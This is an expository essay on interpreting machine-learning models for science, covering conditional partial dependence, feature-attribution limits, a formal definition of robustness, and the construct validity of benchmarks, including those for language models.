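The resulting curve was already known as the conditional partial dependence plot. It averages only over students who have a given Portuguese grade, whereas ordinary partial dependence averages over all students. Suppose that, for students with a 15 in Portuguese, the network predicts a 14 if they study a lot and a 10 if they don't. If half of all students study a lot, ordinary partial dependence gives 12. But if 80% of the students with a 15 study a lot, the conditional version gives 13.2, which is the grade one should expect of them.

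The change also fixes the kitchen scale example, where ordinary partial dependence gave the random offset a line with slope 1. With the conditional version, a larger offset comes with a correspondingly lower reading, so the two cancel out in the model's sum and the line is correctly flat.

In the fourth step, the researcher estimates the curve from limited data. She makes six extra copies of her dataset and shifts the Portuguese grades in them by 1, 2 or 3 points up or down, because she thinks that grades are noisy. For each grade, she then averages the network's predictions over all the students who now have it. This gives her more students per grade, and even an estimate for a grade of 3, which no real student has. But her estimate for a grade of 8 now includes students who really got a 5 or an 11, so it is reliable only if grades are as noisy as she thinks.

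The last step is to quantify the uncertainty, which has two sources:

- **Model error** is the distance between g(m) and g(m̂). It arises because she has the network and not the optimal predictor.
- **Estimation error** is the distance between g(m̂) and her estimate of it. It arises because she averages over a limited number of students.

To see how large they are, she resamples the data, retrains the network and recalculates the curve many times. The spread of the curves gives a confidence interval for each grade. Most of the uncertainty comes from model error. The curve rises between Portuguese grades of about 8 and 17 and looks flat outside that range. But very few students have grades below 8, and the intervals outside the range are wide. The flat parts may therefore not reflect a real pattern, and she can rely on the curve only from 8 to 17.

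Even there, the intervals that include model error depend on the untestable assumption that the learning algorithm is unbiased, meaning that the networks it produces from different samples would on average equal the optimal predictor. If the networks all err in the same direction, retraining won't reveal the error. The 2024 version points to statistical corrections for such bias and notes that resampling may underestimate the spread.

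Freiesleben and colleagues grant that the researcher could do without a network and average the actual mathematics grades of students with each Portuguese grade. They think using a network makes sense when someone else has trained it on data or with resources that she lacks, as with the protein model AlphaFold, or when she already has a model for prediction and wants to learn more from it with little extra effort. The 2022 version adds the case where features are easy to collect but the target is not. A school may have full records for thousands of students who haven't sat the mathematics exam yet, and the network can predict the missing grades.

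For standard tasks such as measuring feature importance, they report early evidence that a rival approach, targeted learning, may do better. It uses machine learning to estimate the quantity of interest directly and then corrects the bias in that estimate. The five steps are therefore more useful for working out what an analysis of a model can mean than for estimating the quantity.

### Fitting the method to the question

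Several existing methods already work as property descriptors, provided they respect the dependencies between features. Freiesleben and colleagues match them with questions, some of which are:

| Question about the students | Method |
|---|---|
| What mathematics grade should one expect, given only the Portuguese grade? | Conditional partial dependence plot |
| How much worse would predictions be without the Portuguese grade, if one knew everything else? | Conditional feature importance |
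| How much does the Portuguese grade improve predictions, averaged over all sets of other features one might already know? | SAGE, a method based on Shapley values |
| Which realistic student, similar to this one, has a higher expected grade? | Plausible counterfactual |

For conditional feature importance, the researcher replaces each Portuguese grade with a random one that fits the student's other features, and measures how much the predictions get worse. In the example, the 90% confidence interval excludes zero, so the Portuguese grade carries information about performance in mathematics that the other features don't. This inference is more reliable than the one from the curve, because it doesn't require a nearly optimal model. If the Portuguese grade added no information, the replaced data would have the same distribution as the real data, and no model could do worse on them on average.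 A score of zero supports a much weaker conclusion, because a poor model may have ignored a useful feature.

The same method gives the kitchen scale's offset a high importance, although its conditional partial dependence curve is flat. Both results are right, because the offset is useful only in combination with the reading. Freiesleben and colleagues think that many disputes about conflicting explanations are of this kind, because two descriptors for the same question must converge with enough data, and any that still disagree must be for different questions. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2025) develop this further for feature importance, with proofs about how to interpret the various scores.

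An auditor can sometimes manage without this care because she can check the model against something such as a law or a set of known answers. A scientist doesn't have the answers yet, so she may report a network's mistake as a discovery unless she audits the network first. She can usefully check whether the model is consistent with what is already known, for example that the prediction should only rise as a certain feature increases.

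But auditors also go wrong if they choose a method without knowing what question they want it to answer. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP, the standard software version of Shapley values, has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

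Suppose a model uses only the Portuguese grade, predicts a 13 for some student and predicts a 10 on average. Completeness then fixes the score at 3. This positive score does not imply that a slightly better Portuguese grade would raise the prediction. The curve could be falling at that point, because one can bend it near the student's grade and adjust it elsewhere to keep the average at 10.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take any rule for deciding from the scores whether the prediction rises or falls near a given input. Let its sensitivity be the probability of recognising a rising model, and its specificity the probability of recognising a falling one, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

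specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem requires that the possible models include simple piecewise linear ones, as neural networks do, and that the average prediction depends partly on inputs outside the neighbourhood in question.

A worst case could be rare in practice, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing when used to determine which way to change a feature or whether the model is sensitive to it. Local methods such as the gradient could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as chance. They recommend defining the task and then querying the model repeatedly, for instance by changing the feature a little and looking at the output.

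This doesn't refute the table above, because SAGE and similar methods measure something different, namely average contributions. But it raises doubts about how often scientists want to know those averages. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival in the trial, but values near zero don't justify that conclusion.

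### From the data to the phenomenon

A property descriptor can at best recover associations in the distribution of the data. A researcher can't learn from the curve for the grades whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve mathematics grades, let alone whether a particular student would have done better with tutoring as a child. One counterfactual suggested for a weak student is a similar student with three absences instead of six and a better expected grade. This is a hypothesis to test and doesn't yet justify telling the student to attend more classes.

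Freiesleben and colleagues mention exceptions in which the ordinary partial dependence curve of an optimal predictor shows a causal effect. This happens if the other features account for everything that influences both grades and meet the further conditions for such an adjustment. A researcher can then use the plot to study causes, even though it is misleading about associations, but only if they already know a lot about the causal structure.

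They also note that the theory assumes i.i.d. data, that realistic data for the conditional methods are hard to generate, and that most software offers only the versions that ignore dependencies between features. They consider images a harder problem because scientists ask about objects, while the model's features are pixels. They agree with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that scientists should prefer a model with readable parts when it predicts as well as an opaque one, but they doubt that scientists can always find such a model.

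In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding lies outside the model. It is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of counters sit on a checkerboard and each counter moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. We can learn from this model without knowing how a programmer implemented it. But without evidence that real people move for such reasons, it shows only how segregation could arise.

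Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises skin cancer from photographs, and doctors have ample evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Another predicts diseases from medical records, partly by using proxies such as a doctor's decision to order a test. A third guesses people's sexual orientation from pictures on dating sites. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones in the womb, although it partly relied on grooming and on conventions for profile pictures. Since the networks barely differ in opacity, she argues, the difference in understanding must come from the link.

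The comparison shows that the link matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. In the skin cancer case, most of the understanding comes from dermatology. To learn something new from the network, a doctor would have to find out what it responds to, using methods like those of Freiesleben and colleagues. These methods establish only the part of the link from the model to the distribution of the data. An optimal predictor for the dating pictures would give accurate facts about those pictures, including grooming, but would add no support for the theory about hormones.

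Philosophers disagree about what kind of model this makes a neural network. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares neural networks to highly idealised toy models, which can teach us something without resembling their targets. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats them as phenomenological models, which capture regularities in observations without giving the mechanism behind them. Jensen's label suits property descriptors better, since P(Y | X) is such a regularity.

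Oh (2024) also uses the idea of holistic representation in a broader defence of post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* argues that explanations can be scientifically valuable even if they only approximate the model, as long as scientists state the limits of the approximation and test what it suggests. His example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. The best network relied less on the insulin-producing beta cells than researchers would have expected, and more on other cells and on nerve structures. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, in patients with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index.

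This is a good example of explanations leading to a discovery, but it supports a weaker claim than the one Freiesleben and colleagues make. The researchers used the heatmaps to decide where to look, and the evidence came from measuring the tissue. Nobody had to show that the heatmaps would answer a stated question if the network were optimal, which would have been difficult with images. Even an unreliable method may be good enough for generating hypotheses if the later tests are strict. Oh concedes that he relies mainly on this one case and has no measure yet of how rough an approximation can be before it stops being useful.

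## What robustness and benchmark scores establish about a model

The five steps for learning about a phenomenon from a model assume i.i.d. data, but models in use are often given data from a different distribution. For example, one model graded eye images for diabetic damage as accurately as certified ophthalmologists, but it couldn't grade many of the images from clinics in Thailand, where the lighting was poor. People in the field would say that the model isn't robust, but they use the word for many things, and three of the most influential textbooks don't list it in their indexes. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) propose a single definition.

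### The definition of robustness

In everyday speech, robustness belongs to one thing, such as a reliable coffee machine. Freiesleben and Grote think that a claim about robustness is incomplete until someone has specified four things:

- the robustness target T, which should stay stable (for example, a model's accuracy)
- the robustness modifier M, whose changes the target should withstand (for example, the scanner that takes the images)
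- the modifier domain D, which is the set of changes considered
- the target tolerance α, which is the largest acceptable change in the target

T is robust to M if

d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in D

Here d measures the distance between the target's original value and its value after the change. As in the work on recourse, do(M) = m means that someone sets M to m. Suppose a hospital sends its sickest patients to its oldest scanner. The model may do badly on images from that scanner only because these patients are hard to diagnose. The definition instead concerns how accurate the model would be if the hospital switched scanners and changed nothing else. The model counts as robust to the switch if its accuracy would stay stable, even if nobody ever makes the switch.

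Freiesleben and Grote's formula needs a small correction, because they call T a random variable but define d on single values of T. That definition works when the target is an accuracy, which is one number, but when the target varies at random, d must compare distributions or averages.

The right domain and tolerance depend on the application. A model that supports clinical decisions needs a lower tolerance than one that filters out emails from fraudulent publishers. A domain that contains every possible change is rarely useful, because every model's performance drops on some distributions.

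Take an invented X-ray model that is right about 92% of images under training conditions, and suppose that the hospital accepts a change of up to 5 percentage points:

| Scanner | Accuracy | Change from 92% | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2 points | Yes |
| B | 89% | 3 points | Yes |
| C | 78% | 14 points | No |

The model is robust if the domain contains only scanners A and B, but not if it also contains C. Nobody can check a vendor's claim that the model is "robust to new scanners" unless the vendor specifies which scanners.

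### What the definition covers

Freiesleben and Grote apply the definition to several problems that researchers usually study separately. Most of their examples use a model that detects COVID-19 from X-rays. For natural distribution shifts, the target is the model's performance in use, and the modifier is the distribution of the data it receives in use. The domain might include new cameras, different lighting or a different mix of patients. Adversarial attacks have the same target and modifier, but the domain consists of small changes designed to cause errors.

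The model's own predictions can also shift the data. If a hospital uses the model to decide whom to treat first, people who distrust algorithms may go elsewhere, leaving the hospital with different patients from those the model was trained on. The hospital can retrain the model on the new patients, but this may drive away others. The model can reach a stable state in which it does well and causes no further shift, but only under demanding conditions.

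Explanations can be targets too. Researchers have made LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations give any result they wanted by altering the model only in regions without data. Some heatmaps have the opposite defect. They hardly depend on the details of the model they are supposed to explain, so they are robust to changes in it. The definition therefore describes a kind of stability without implying that it is desirable.

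Freiesleben and Grote take this coverage as evidence against the view that "robustness" is an umbrella term for unrelated things. It does show that the problems share a form, but the form is so general that nearly anything in the process of building and using a model can be a target, as long as the modifier comes earlier. Problems that share a form also need not share causes or remedies, since a defence against doctored images, for example, doesn't address the problem of patients avoiding the hospital.

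Philosophers of science already had a concept of robustness analysis, but it differs from robustness testing in machine learning. Scientists compare many models that predict the same result and look for what the models have in common. Many climate models, for instance, predict warming and include greenhouse gases as a cause, which supports the claim that these gases cause warming in the real world. In machine learning, researchers usually test one model on many kinds of data. They care mainly about its predictions, and its opacity makes it hard to find structure it shares with other models. When they have several models, they tend to combine them to get better predictions.

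### Whether robustness reduces to something else

Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness is distinct from extrapolation, generalization and low uncertainty. If it were the same as one of these, a separate theory of robustness would be of little use.

Extrapolation means making predictions for inputs outside the region that the training data cover. Freiesleben and Grote say it presupposes that the relationship between features and target, P(Y | X), stays the same. Robustness doesn't, since it can also mean withstanding changes in that relationship. Their example is label shift, which they illustrate with a model that predicts COVID-19 from symptoms. The model learned from 2020 data, but by the end of 2022 the virus had mutated, and a dry cough and loss of smell were less common among infected people.

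This isn't label shift in the standard sense. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), which Freiesleben and Grote cite for the term, defines it as a change in how common each label is, P(Y), while P(X | Y) stays the same. In the COVID example, P(X | Y) changes.

The argument still holds despite the mistake, because real label shift also changes P(Y | X). Suppose that 60% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people have a cough. If half of the people tested are infected, someone with a cough has an 86% chance of being infected. If only 5% are infected, the chance is 24%.

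A model generalizes in the i.i.d. sense if it has a low error on new data from the same distribution. This guarantees nothing about other distributions, so generalization isn't sufficient for robustness. Freiesleben and Grote add that it is necessary, but this doesn't follow from their definition. A model that is right 50% of the time on every scanner generalizes poorly, but its accuracy never changes, so it is robust with a tolerance of zero. They also say that analysing a model's robustness is only meaningful once it generalizes well enough. This is more defensible, but it makes generalization a precondition that they add to the definition.

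The definition also goes wrong when a model improves. If a new scanner raised the X-ray model's accuracy from 92% to 99%, the change of 7 points would exceed the tolerance, and the model would fail. For performance, one should count only the drops:

max(0, T − (T | do(M) = m)) ≤ α

This is no longer a distance in the mathematical sense, because it treats the two directions differently. The symmetric version is often right for explanations and single predictions, where a change in either direction may be unwelcome.

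A critic might reply that people who talk about generalization often mean generalization to other distributions. Freiesleben and Grote object that this notion doesn't specify which distributions count or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. But one can specify both, and the result is very close to their own definition of robustness with performance as the target. Their better argument is that robustness also applies to predictions and explanations.

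*Robustness and Generalization* (2010) proves that a learning algorithm generalizes if and only if it is "weakly robust", which seems to contradict them. An algorithm is robust in this sense if the possible data points can be divided into groups so that a test point has a similar loss to any training point in its group. The weak version compares average losses. The theorem is compatible with their claim because it concerns a learning algorithm, not the effect of a new scanner on a finished model. But it shows that at least one property that people reasonably call robustness is equivalent to generalization. The broad concept of robustness may still be irreducible to generalization, even though some of its special cases are not.

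In practice, researchers often treat robustness and performance as the same thing. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* objects that they mostly measure robustness by ordinary performance scores, such as accuracy, without a theoretical justification.

Uncertainty quantification is the closest relative, because it also asks how a target responds to changes. But it weights the possible changes by their probability, while robustness gives every change in the domain the same status. Suppose the hospital uses scanner A for 60% of its images, B for 39% and C for 1%. The X-ray model's expected accuracy is

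0.60 × 90 + 0.39 × 89 + 0.01 × 78 ≈ 89.5%

This average is only 2.5 points below the model's accuracy under training conditions, but the model still isn't robust over all three scanners, and patients scanned with scanner C face a much higher risk of a wrong diagnosis. Freiesleben and Grote recommend robustness for evaluating a model as a whole, since nobody may know how likely each deployment condition is. They recommend uncertainty estimates for helping a doctor decide whether to trust a single prediction.

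The contrast holds, but the choice of domain can itself depend on probability. If the hospital leaves out scanner C because it is rarely used, the model passes. Whoever defined the domain has then judged how likely scanner C is to be used, though more crudely than with a percentage.

### Later work on the definition

Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, takes up the definition and proves a limit on robustness. In the proof, a classifier's output is robust only if it stays the same for every realistic image within some fixed distance ε. The proof also assumes that one can turn any realistic image into any other by gradual changes, passing only through realistic images. One can then get from an image that the model classifies as a 2 to any other realistic image in steps smaller than ε. If the model always classifies 2s robustly, it must also classify the next image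 as a 2, and the one after it, and so on to the last. So the model can be robust in this sense only if it classifies every realistic image as a 2 or none of them. A more general theorem, adapted from a paradox about knowledge, doesn't need the assumption about gradual changes.

Letting ε shrink near the decision boundary avoids the problem, but then typical neural networks that recognise stop signs count as robust, even if they are badly trained. Hornischer finds a third version more promising. It requires most inputs near the original to get the same output, with closer inputs given more weight.

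This does not affect the scanner example, because the predictions for a few images can change without moving the accuracy by more than 5 points. It is a problem for anyone who makes each individual prediction a target and tolerates no change. It also raises some doubt about the irreducibility argument, because the third version weights changes by probability, and Freiesleben and Grote say this weighting distinguishes uncertainty quantification from robustness.

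Lawyers and auditors need the four parts too. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, but gives no metrics or thresholds. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the existing European standard for neural networks defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, an unlimited domain of the kind Freiesleben and Grote reject. Tamponi and colleagues build on Freiesleben and Grote's account and call for standards that fit each use. A video filter for children, for example, should keep stable the share of approved videos that are harmless, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. They also treat generalization as a precondition, assuming that a system already performs well under standard conditions.

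*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) similarly asks auditors to state which conditions they tested and which they excluded. It also asks them to check whether making a system more robust has worsened its accuracy, fairness or privacy. This check is useful because the definition considers one target at a time.

### What a benchmark score supports

A model's score may be perfectly stable and still not measure what people think it measures. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity, meaning the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the idea to benchmarks, which are standard prediction problems with public data, a metric and a ranking of models. They write the reasoning as

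M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, I is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and A contains the assumptions that make the step valid. Researchers should state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against them, and then cut the conclusion back to what the evidence supports. Stronger conclusions generally need more kinds of validity:

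| Validity | Main conditions | What the score can then support |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The test data are i.i.d., plentiful and independent of the models | The expected error on new data of the same kind |
| External | Performance is robust across related problems, data and metrics | The error on other relevant benchmarks |
| Content | The problem, data and metric represent the task | Performance on the task in general |
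| Consequential | The metric reflects the costs of errors, and the task fits the application | Usefulness in practice |
| Auxiliary | The models are diverse enough, and the data include all relevant features | The best performance anyone could achieve |

On ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, the lowest error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. When other researchers recreated the dataset, models did 11–14% worse on the new version, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet also represents image classification imperfectly, since 120 of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds and about a fifth of its images have several plausible labels. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the rankings carry over to image classification in general but the error rates don't. This seems right, though they overstate the evidence a little when they describe the rankings as almost perfectly preserved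 on other tasks. The correlation they report is 0.55, rising to 0.86 for large datasets.

The WeatherBench case is about whether a good score justifies using a model. The neural network GraphCast beat the leading physical forecasting system on several of the benchmark's key metrics. But the default metrics penalise errors about storms too little, and GraphCast doesn't provide the uncertainty estimates that energy companies need. The direction of an error also matters to these companies, because overestimating sunshine risks a blackout, while underestimating it leads to a temporary surplus. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend the right penalty but attribute the blackouts to the wrong error. A company can partly close the gap between the benchmark and its needs by adding its own metric to WeatherBench.

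In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds from a survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a layoff. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only that predictions of this kind are likely to remain poor overall, especially for young and marginalised people. The scores would show that such events are inherently unpredictable only if the best models were close to the optimal predictor and the survey had missed nothing important. The first condition is doubtful with 12,942 features and so few families. Interviews with 40 of the children and their families suggest that the second is false. One girl got better grades than predicted because of a strong social network outside her family, which the survey hadn't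 recorded.

The framework doesn't provide a rule for how far to scale back a conclusion. The formula requires the assumptions to be true, but the evidence usually supports them only to some degree, so two careful researchers could reach different conclusions.

These benchmarks have fairly definite tasks, but foundation models often don't, because developers train them on broad data and others then adapt them to many tasks. Grote, Freiesleben and Berens (2024) argue in *Foundation models in healthcare require rethinking reliability* that such models violate basic principles of the usual way of assessing reliability, so people need different guarantees before they can trust them. For example, a low test error on reading X-rays gives a hospital little evidence that the model will also summarise patients' notes well.

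### Claims about what language models can do

Researchers now use benchmarks to credit large language models with reasoning, morality or theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think). In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that researchers should first say how the ability relates to other abilities and to observable tasks. Such a theory is called a nomological network, an idea the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl introduced in 1955.

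To measure reasoning, Freiesleben starts with a well-supported theory of human cognition, which includes tasks such as continuing 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and solving logical syllogisms. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. Across models, it should rise with scores for working memory and be unrelated to those for emotional intelligence. If a model does extremely well at reasoning and very badly at working memory, as some studies suggest, either the benchmark is poor or the theory doesn't fit language models. It's impossible to tell which from the data alone, but he would usually suspect the benchmark first.

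*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to that suspicion. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks and found patterns in the choice of phenomena, tasks and metrics that undermine the resulting claims. The review doesn't show that nomological networks are the best remedy. The reviewers' checklist includes correlations with related and unrelated abilities, but also whether a test looks sensible, covers its subject and predicts other outcomes.

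One of the two main rivals to Freiesleben's proposal is Borsboom's causal account, on which a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this demands too much, because interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition, not for reasoning as a whole. But Borsboom has a good point that correlations are never enough. If larger models do better at almost everything, reasoning and working memory scores will rise together whether or not the tests measure either ability. For the same reason, emotional intelligence scores may correlate with reasoning scores even if both tests are good. Freiesleben replies that the right correlations are at least necessary if there is a causal structure, and partly justify using psychological terms if there isn't. This defence is fairly modest and leaves open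 how strong the correlations must be.

Messick and Kane's inferential account treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka used this account a year earlier, but Freiesleben now objects that it offers little help in working out what "reasoning" means. He does accept that the approaches can complement each other and that Kane recommends nomological networks for theoretical concepts. The change makes sense, because what counts as a good weather forecast is much clearer than what counts as reasoning. The inferential account may still be enough for many practical decisions. A company that wants a model to fill in tax forms can check whether higher scores go with fewer mistakes on them, without settling whether the model can reason.
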